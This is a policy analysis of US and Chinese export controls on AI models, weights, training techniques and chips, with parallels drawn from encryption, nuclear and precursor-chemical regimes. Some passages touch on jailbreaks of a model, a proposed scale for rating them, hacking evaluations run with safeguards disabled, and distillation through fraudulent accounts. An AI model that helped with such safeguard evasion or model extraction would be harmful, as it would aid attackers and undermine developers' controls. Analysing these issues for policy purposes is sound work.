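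Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out an option between the two. BIS has a holding category, ECCN 0Y521, for items it has not yet classified permanently. Once officials knew which technical features concerned them, they could publish an entry in that category that applied to every developer. This would be quicker than an ordinary rule, and companies could read the entry.

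The letter's worldwide reach was also legally doubtful. Commerce relied partly on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, a power it had apparently never used. It also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown observes that applying that regulation to every foreign person was unprecedented.

### Whether access is an export

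Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to weights, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected foreign employees who handle them, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

To restrict customers, Commerce had to treat access to the running model as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that access to cloud software was not an export, and companies still rely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

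Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model with ordinary software. Under export rules, it is an export to show a foreigner a program's source code (the version engineers write), but not the version that computers run. The law makes this distinction even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from the running version. Commerce could reply that customers can train a rival model on Fable's answers, but according to the essay, that possibility probably does not make every conversation a transfer of the technology. This seems the better reading of the existing rules, whatever Congress decides they should be.

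Controlling answers would avoid this problem, since a customer does receive them. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled military data. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was right. If the law covers such answers, every large AI company may already be exporting them. A company would have to judge each answer as the model wrote it, often without knowing the user's nationality, so officials would need to concentrate on a few very dangerous subjects.

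### Kimi K3 and foreign availability

American export law allows BIS to remove or modify a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item. The Chinese company Moonshot AI created a test case for this provision on 16 July 2026, when it released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

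| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program, in 41 tasks based on recent flaws in a browser component | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Whether Kimi K3 was "comparable" depends on the task. It was far behind at writing the most serious exploits, but it scored 32 per cent overall on the exploit benchmark, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It also completed one attack, on a network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. The exploit results are quite uncertain because they come from a single benchmark.

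The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for a spy who steals the weights, but an ordinary customer gets a model that refuses many requests to carry out attacks. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it may have been more useful than a stronger closed model to a criminal who cannot steal weights. The evaluation did not set out to measure this.

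In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that denying access to American models drives customers to Chinese ones. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of such restrictions. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

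The argument is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order can only have influenced how Z.ai sold the model. Most of the growth on OpenRouter also came before the order, and price is an obvious alternative explanation. Gordon (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. The argument from trust is stronger, because a foreign hospital or bank that lost Fable 5 overnight now has a reason to keep an open model in reserve, even if it is worse.

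A control on closed weights can still protect a lead while one exists. Gordon cites a Chinese developer's estimate that it was three to six months behind the leading models. That may be enough time for defenders to use the stronger model to find and repair flaws first, but it is too short for a control list that takes a year or more to revise.

### Guarding the weights where they are

Nuclear operators protect plutonium and enriched uranium with fences, guards and staff checks, and inspectors measure the stock. Most of this also applies to model weights, but measuring the stock would not reveal a theft because copying a file leaves the original intact. Only a record of the copying would reveal it.

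A holder of valuable weights therefore has to control who can read the file and how fast data can leave the building. It can restrict access to a few people, log every use, and keep the weights on machines that do not allow copying to portable drives. The size of a large model helps, because a 5.6-terabyte file would take about twelve hours to send over a connection of one gigabit a second, and more than five days at a tenth of that speed. Answers to customers are mostly short text, so a developer could tightly limit outgoing traffic from these machines. A thief could compress the file or send it in small pieces, but that would leave more time for someone to notice.

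The 2025 rule contained security duties of this kind. Companies using the exception for allied countries had until 15 January 2026 to store the weights in facilities that met standards for data protection, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff checks, but BIS abandoned enforcement before then. Even if BIS had enforced them, these duties would have applied only to weights that a company exported, not to copies on a developer's servers in California. Export law regulates what a holder sends abroad and does little to prevent theft at home. Nuclear operators, by contrast, need a licence to possess the material at all, and a government that wanted equivalent protection for weights would need a similar domestic law.

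Staff checks are also better than a general ban on foreigners. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and that a ban shuts out most of the engineers. They overstate the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the June letter did not cover, but the letter was still a blunt way to protect model weights. Just Security recommends the control plans that universities and defence companies already use, which combine screening with logs, restricted rooms and regular audits.

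Controls on access cover customers who use a model without having a copy of its weights. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, and that software has none. This is right about a model whose weights have been published, but Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint, as customers around the world found on 12 June. A chip seller has no such control over hardware it has already delivered.

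The difficulty is deciding when to use that power. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same. Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so officials would need to set the ratings or check them. But a published scale would have given both sides more definite criteria to argue about in June.

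### Once the weights are public

A government cannot recall published weights by adding them to a control list. It can order a website to remove the file, but that does not affect the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with suitable chips can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

Any control has to come before publication, from a government with authority over the developer. British and American evaluators published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the deadline for releasing its weights, but neither government could have told Moonshot to wait, as China could have. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. It could apply a similar check to the release of weights, much as its controls on precursor chemicals reach producers that other governments cannot.

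After a model's weights are published, governments can still restrict the chips that run a large model and prosecute people who use it to commit crimes. They can also help defenders prepare. A hospital's security team can download the same weights as an attacker and search its own systems for flaws, if it has the chips to run the model and enough staff to fix what it finds.

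## Training techniques as a controlled item

A developer cannot recall a training technique or model weights after publishing them. A technique is also harder to guard than a file, because an engineer can explain it at a conference or use it at a new employer. Export law covers knowledge only when it is closely connected to an item on a control list, and most of what engineers know about training AI models is not.

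### When knowledge needs a licence

The Wassenaar Arrangement defines technology as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It includes documents, such as plans and formulae, and technical assistance, such as teaching a customer's staff. An exporter generally needs a licence for technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance, characteristics or functions described in the list.

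The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the word "required" only to the part of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level. In its example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Methods A, B and C let a manufacturer reach no more than 399. Adding D and E takes the product past 400, so only D and E are required technology, although the manufacturer uses all five.

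This example works because no amount of A, B and C makes up for the lack of D and E. AI developers can often make up for a missing technique. If a government listed models above a certain test score, one developer might reach the score with a new technique and another with an old technique and three times as many chips. The new technique would be hard to call peculiarly responsible for a result that others get without it. The test also applies only if there is a listed item, and the American list no longer has an entry for model weights.

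Two exemptions narrow the law further. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts information from the American rules once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from an open website or a library. It also exempts an algorithm or dataset that a researcher sends to a journal hoping to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* covers results that scientists ordinarily share and intend to publish. This second exemption ends if a company decides to keep the result to itself. As under the 2025 rule on weights, a company with a listed secret method might therefore need a licence to explain it to a foreign employee, but not to publish it.

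Brockmann of SIPRI concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms have too many applications to pass the "required" test in most cases, even when the finished model is controlled. Training data is more likely to pass because people select and label it for a purpose that is often evident from the data. Thousands of infrared pictures of tanks, labelled by type and angle, would have few uses apart from training a weapon to recognise tanks. Arms producers often commission such data for their own use, which makes it easier to classify.

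This approach is workable for narrow military systems. It does little about general-purpose models, because training on a set of solved mathematics problems may improve a model's reasoning on every subject, including dangerous ones. Brockmann suggests adding list entries for sensitive applications, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that exporters could use to classify the related data and models.

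### An American entry for satellite-image software

BIS has tried listing AI training software directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for every country except Canada, starting on the day of publication, 6 January. It covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of model that recognises images, to analyse pictures of the ground. A program had to do all of the following to fall under the entry:

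- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses
- adjust the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- train the network to detect the object from those examples
- find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern

An engineer could check each of these, unlike the "standard execution path" in the intrusion-software definition. But the entry reads like a description of one existing product, and that precision made it easy to avoid. A developer could replace the graphical interface with typed commands and no longer need a licence.

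The control was strict for the companies it did cover. Law360's *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software* pointed out that a company needed a licence to show the source code to a foreign employee on a work visa in the United States, even if that employee had written it.

BIS had used its temporary holding category, in which an entry expires after a year unless officials renew it. They may renew it twice if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant supplier group. The government proposed it to Wassenaar, but the pandemic kept members from formally meeting in 2020, and their discussions in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The second renewal ran to 6 January 2023, and any further renewal needed a published finding by the head of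 BIS. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a reproduction of the official table, still showed that expiry date in June 2026, with no amendment since January 2022. The control therefore appears to have lapsed after three years, without any other country having to adopt it.

### China's entry for recommendation algorithms

China's government wrote a much vaguer entry and got more use out of it. On 28 August 2020 it added "personalised information push" technology based on data analysis to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, whose main asset is the system that chooses each user's next video.

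The entry specified no performance level and could describe the software behind almost any shopping or news app. But ByteDance understood that the entry applied to it and said it would comply. In March 2023 China's commerce ministry said that a forced sale of TikTok would involve exporting technology and would need approval. A joint venture with American investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 per cent and licensed the algorithm to the venture, which was to retrain it on American users' data.

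The listing gave Beijing a veto over one very visible transaction, and its vague wording did no harm there. It would work less well against thousands of small transfers between people who had never heard of the catalogue. The listing also did not keep the technique secret, since ByteDance engineers published a paper in 2022 on Monolith, a recommendation system they had built.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

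Encryption was the longest test of a control on published methods. Until 1996 the United States treated most strong encryption software as a munition, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could usually export mass-market products only with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many as a 40-bit one. In January 1997 a Berkeley student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

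In the 1990s, US export controls treated the same encryption code differently on paper and on a disk. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could export. Volunteers in Norway later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into working software.

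Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999 that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. It held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the controls were valid. The cases therefore make a ban on publishing training code legally risky but do not rule it out.

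In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength after a technical review, and let people post source code online if they told the government where. The lawsuits were one reason. Another was foreign competition. A 1999 George Washington University survey had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so the export controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone.

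The US government never fully exempted published encryption. A rule reproduced in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) excluded encryption software from the general exemption for public information, and the eCFR text of August 2026 still controls some published encryption software. The 2026 text also controls files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could in principle add a similar exception for AI training code, though it would have to defend the exception in court.

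Export controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary products for several years. They also left those products less secure long afterward. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak "export-grade" keys, because programmers had never removed support for them. Training techniques are easier to control than encryption in one respect, because a laptop can run an encryption program but using a method for training a large model takes many chips.

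### A hypothetical entry for reasoning models

Suppose BIS had tried in late 2024 to list that year's most important new training technique. In September OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, but it kept the details secret. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong school students, o1 scored 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

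A careful drafter might have controlled technology for training a language model by reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning. The control would have applied only where a program grades the answers, the model scores above 50 per cent on that competition, and the reinforcement stage uses more than 10²⁴ operations. This definition combines function, performance and scale, and it would probably have covered o1 and exempted most university research.

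On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on its R1 model and released the weights. As the National Security Policy Center's *Beyond Export Controls* (2025) describes, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program gives each a reward *r*, and training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

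advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek published this formula in February 2024, before OpenAI released o1. An early version of R1, trained with the formula and without worked examples to imitate, improved from 16 to 71 per cent on the AIME 2024 maths competition.

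| Part of the draft entry | What the R1 paper would have done to it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with automatic scoring | Put a working method outside the American rules, as published information |
| Score above 50 per cent | Shown engineers everywhere how to pass it |
| More than 10²⁴ operations in the reinforcement stage | Shown that about a fifth of that was enough |

The last figure is an estimate. The policy center gives $5.6 million as R1's training cost, but that number comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 2 × 10²³ operations.

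DeepSeek's paper would have made the entry largely pointless after about four months, and only China's government could have stopped it, because DeepSeek is outside American jurisdiction. The entry could still have covered OpenAI's unpublished details, such as how to keep a very large training run stable. Those may have been worth protecting, but OpenAI was already keeping them secret for commercial reasons. By publishing the entry, BIS would also have shown rivals which o1 features its officials considered most important.

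### Distillation

A developer can also obtain some of a model's abilities without learning how its maker trained it. In distillation, engineers train a model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one. Companies routinely use this method to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. The practice is disputed when a developer distils a competitor's model against its terms of use.

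In February 2026 Anthropic said that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the average answer contained 1,000 tokens, the exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions in a full training run. Those tokens would cost $800,000 even at the $50 per million that Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. Distillation therefore cannot replace the main training run, but it can be a cheap substitute for the expensive examples used in later stages of training. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls because it gives a Chinese developer the benefit of training done on chips it could not buy.

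Export law on technology fits distillation badly. Just Security explains that a model's answer to a customer probably doesn't count as "published", because only one person receives it. But the answer would need a licence only if it contained controlled information, such as a missile design, and distillers mostly want ordinary reasoning and code. Just Security also argues that the AI company would count as the exporter, even if the user had tricked the model. A broader control on answers would therefore penalise the company whose model was being copied.

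American laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are also probably not enough to deal with state-backed extraction on an industrial scale, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026). Suspects are usually abroad, and a company would struggle to prove that particular answers from its model gave a rival particular abilities.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would have officials identify foreign companies behind "model extraction attacks", publish a list of them, and authorise sanctions or a place on the Entity List. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day. In October members of both parties proposed a separate bill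 for federal guidance on such attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

The April bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation by October. China's government had warned of countermeasures in September.

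The bill sensibly targets conduct rather than the technique, much as BIS did when it listed NSO. A student who distils a model with permission would face little legal risk if Congress defines an attack by the use of false accounts and the evasion of limits. The Center for Data Innovation worries that the bill as drafted could discourage legitimate research. Sanctions would also leave a gap that Martindale (2026) identifies in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*: a developer can buy recorded conversations from third parties without opening an account. Companies can make copying harder themselves. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method of drawing out the model's reasoning.

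It is uncertain how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. The number of fake accounts is good evidence that developers try to distill these models, but it does not show how much they gain. DeepSeek had itself developed and published the main method used for R1.

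### Banning research by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless development stops, wants states to restrict research directly. In November 2025 four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². States would register and inspect any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

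The research ban follows from the limits on training. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in about four and a half years, and monitors would no longer detect the training run. To keep a compute limit effective, a state would have to lower it repeatedly or slow the research.

Restrictions on training techniques would be harder to verify than limits on chips, because inspectors can count chips but cannot see someone improve an algorithm on a whiteboard. The MIRI researchers accept that no single method is enough and propose combining several, including interviews with researchers, whistleblower protection and intelligence gathering. The limit on chips would also help. Sixteen H100s would take just over a year to supply the chip-hours DeepSeek spent on R1's additional training, and they lack the memory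 to train a model of that size. But they are plenty for small experiments. Within days of R1's release, another Berkeley student and his colleagues reproduced its basic effect in a small model for about $30.

Scientists also object that a ban would stop useful work, since the method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train does the same for a medical one. The draft replies that people could keep using existing AI applications, and that the remaining loss is worth accepting to avoid extinction. This will persuade only those who think the danger is both likely and near. Nuclear physics offers a partial precedent. American physicists agreed to withhold papers on fission in 1940, and since 1946 US law has treated information on nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it. But in 1979 the government got a court order to stop The Progressive magazine from explaining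 the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. A US ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override.

"Research that advances towards superintelligence" could describe most of computer science. To narrow it, the MIRI draft names areas, such as more efficient training methods, and has a technical body revise the boundaries. This helps, but researchers still could not always tell in advance whether a faster way to multiply matrices was forbidden. A narrower ban, on methods for training large models across scattered computers, would be easier to define and would protect the chip counts that the rest of the agreement needs. It would also stop universities that cannot afford a data centre from pooling their chips.

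## Policing: notifications, end-use rules and diversion

Governments developed most of their methods for policing control lists while regulating goods shipped in drums and crates. A sale goes through checks in a fairly fixed sequence, and the first applies before anyone has placed an order. AI chips are shipped in crates too, but the governments that restrict them use only some of these checks.

### Registration and suspicious orders

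In the United States, a company that sells the more tightly controlled drug precursors must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, which can inspect its premises and withdraw the registration. The European Union requires a licence for its strictest category of chemicals and a simpler registration for the next strictest. Officials therefore know which companies to inspect, and honest traders have a reason to be careful because one bad sale could put them out of business.

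Registered sellers must also report odd orders, which under American law include those with unusually large quantities or uncommon methods of payment or delivery. A seller that has supplied the same paint makers for years is better placed than a customs officer to notice a new customer who wants ten times as much and offers cash.

Under the 1988 drug convention, governments should warn one another about suspicious shipments, but they do so unevenly. Only nine governments reported stopping any shipments on their forms for 2023, and they had stopped most of these for administrative reasons. The International Narcotics Control Board knew of other shipments that governments had stopped on evidence of possible diversion but had not reported.

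### Licences and shared refusals

Nuclear suppliers and Wassenaar members rely more on export licences. The exporter usually has to attach a statement in which the buyer describes the end use and promises not to resell the goods without permission. A dishonest buyer may lie in this statement, so a good licensing office also asks whether the buyer has a factory that could use the goods.

A buyer that one government has turned down can try a supplier in another country. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore notify one another when they refuse to license a dual-use item. A member that receives an application for essentially the same sale is expected to consult the government that refused before approving it. It may still approve the sale, but it will know why the other government refused. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a weaker rule for sensitive goods. A member that approves a sale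 another member refused in the previous three years only has to report the approval, within 60 days.

Sharing refusals gives small licensing offices some of the knowledge of large ones. It does little to stop suppliers outside the group, such as the Malaysian factory that worked for the Khan network, or a buyer who returns under a new company name.

### Catch-all controls and what an exporter must know

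Catch-all controls cover goods that are not on any control list. The American ones date from the early 1990s, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They require a licence for any American product if the exporter has "knowledge" that it will help someone develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a similar provision to its guidelines in 2004.

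An exporter has "knowledge" here if it knows of the prohibited use, is aware of a high probability of one, or deliberately avoids finding out. It must also resolve any "red flags" before it ships, such as a customer with no background in the field, a buyer who declines installation and training, or a freight company listed as the final address. EU law starts from the narrower test of whether the exporter is aware of the prohibited use, though member states may extend this to suspicion.

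Officials sometimes know things that an exporter could not discover. BIS can then send the exporter an "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, or give the same notice orally. In CSET's example, a foreign company plans to pass an American AI model to a buyer who might use it to develop a missile. BIS could stop that transfer without putting any model on a control list.

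A related rule bars Americans from supporting anyone's development of these weapons, even with published software or foreign technology. An American engineer who taught a foreign bioweapons programme to use an open-weight model would break the law, even though anyone could download the model and the training methods for free. This seems to be the best existing way to restrict the use of published weights and techniques, but it applies only to people within American jurisdiction and only to the worst uses.

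Catch-all controls are weakest against a convincing cover story. If every document lists an oil refinery as the pipes' destination and nothing looks odd, the exporter has no knowledge of a prohibited use and needs no licence. Prosecutors have to prove what an exporter knew in order to convict it.

### Notice to the importing country

A licensing office seldom knows whether a trading company on another continent is genuine, but the authorities there can find out. The drug convention uses their knowledge through pre-export notification, which governments have mostly handled since 2006 on an INCB website called PEN Online. It works as follows:

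1. The importing government formally asks to receive notices. By November 2024, 122 governments had done so.
2. A company asks its own government for permission to export a listed chemical. An official there enters the exporter, the importer, the chemical, the quantity and the expected date of dispatch.
3. The importing country's authority checks whether the importer is licensed and whether the quantity is plausible. For some chemicals it can compare the order with the country's estimated legitimate needs for the year.
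4. The authority accepts the shipment, asks for more time or objects. EU law allows it 15 working days to reply.
5. The exporting government releases, holds or cancels the shipment. Under the EU rule, it may release the shipment if it hears nothing.

In March 2025, governments stopped three tons of the fentanyl precursor 1-boc-4-piperidone this way. Traffickers could have used it to make between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses, according to Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment*. Before the chemical's listing took effect in December 2024, exporters would not have had to notify anyone of such a shipment.

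Governments monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments through PEN Online in 2025. Mishra says that more than 190 countries and territories took part. That looks too high, because INCB counted registered users in 170 that July.

Importing governments objected to 8 per cent of the notices in the year to November 2024, or about 2,750. Most objections concerned paperwork, and exporters later released most of those shipments, so the number of objections is a poor measure of how many traffickers the system caught. More worryingly, importing authorities had viewed only 85 per cent of all notices since 2006, and at that rate they would miss about 5,000 a year.

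Even a notice that officials read may not prevent diversion. France gave notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. The International Narcotics Control Board identified it as suspicious and, after talks with the countries involved, concluded that someone had probably diverted it inside the European Union. If so, the shipment never reached Libya, and the authorities there could not have inspected it.

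### Missing reports

Many governments also file the Board's yearly form on precursors late or not at all. Only 81 of the convention's 191 state parties, or 42 per cent, filed the form for 2023 by the deadline of 30 June 2024. Twenty-six, including Libya, had not filed for at least ten years.

Many of the missing countries are small or poor and presumably have higher priorities than an annual survey of industrial chemicals. Traffickers can route chemicals through these countries because shipments there go unrecorded. More than 45 countries and territories also had estimates of their legitimate needs that were over ten years old, and several had claimed needs far above what they imported, which makes a trafficker's order look normal.

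### Declarations and inspections of weapons chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds plant inspections. Before the pandemic the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, roughly 70 per cent of them at plants that made unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours' notice for Schedule 3, which is enough time to tidy records but hardly enough to rebuild a production line. Inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration and may take samples.

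Members also declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they exported to and imported from every other country. The OPCW can compare the exporter's figure with the importer's. Many of these figures don't match, often for routine reasons such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. The comparison is still useful because each government has to examine its own traders to explain the difference.

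A member that suspects another of cheating may demand an inspection of any site, declared or not, and the other may not refuse. No member made such a demand in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser would risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, and the accused might demand an inspection in return.

### Checks after delivery

IAEA inspectors keep returning to a nuclear plant for as long as it holds safeguarded material. For most other exports, a government checks once or not at all. BIS officers make roughly 1,000 to 1,500 visits a year, across all kinds of goods, to check whether an item is where the buyer said it would be.

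End-use checks need the host government's consent, and China was slow to give it, so in October 2022 BIS set a timetable. If a government prevents a check on a company for 60 days, BIS puts the company on a public list of buyers it cannot verify. After another 60 days, it may move the company to the Entity List. The threat to its companies gives the host government a reason to allow checks, as long as those companies still want American goods.

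### How restricted chips reach Chinese users

Chinese companies obtain restricted AI chips by smuggling them or by renting them in other countries. Smugglers usually start with a reseller or a newly formed company that appears to be the final customer. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four US federal cases since 2025 that involve hundreds of millions of dollars of chips and follow the same route, through shell companies and false paperwork.

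In August 2025 federal agents arrested two Chinese nationals in California over shipments worth tens of millions of dollars, according to GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). In December prosecutors in Texas announced that a company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Others in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the same day as the prosecutors' announcement, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

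In the much larger Super Micro case of March 2026, a Bangkok company, OBON, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Grunewald points out that these would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand had only a few hundred. A seller who asked where the servers would be installed should have become suspicious. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

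Chips may also pass through several unlikely owners once they are in China. According to financing documents that Grunewald cites, the banned Nvidia servers that Moonshot AI rents belong to a drone distributor, whose supplier was owned by an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Renting chips was generally legal until November 2026, as long as neither their owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Customs checks could not detect the rentals because no chips crossed the Chinese border.

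### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of using both routes. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as security. This gave Alibaba much of the benefit of owning the chips while Megaspeed remained the owner on paper.

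Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. In its public statement, the Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing.

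The evidence of smuggling is weaker than the evidence of renting. At the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips, leaving 50,000 missing. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

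Outsiders cannot settle this, because Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. An independent inspector with a register of serial numbers could have settled it in weeks. The case also suggests that checks after delivery are slow, since Megaspeed had been importing chips for about a year or more before the investigation began and continued for at least another year before the audit.

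### Estimates of the smuggled volume

Nobody records smuggled chips, so analysts look for mismatches in trade statistics, much as the OPCW does with chemicals. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

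SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives larger figures in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026). The article reports that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. It attributes most of the gap to how the two governments count. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, even if it came through Malaysia. The gap therefore shows that servers took an indirect route, but not that they contained banned chips.

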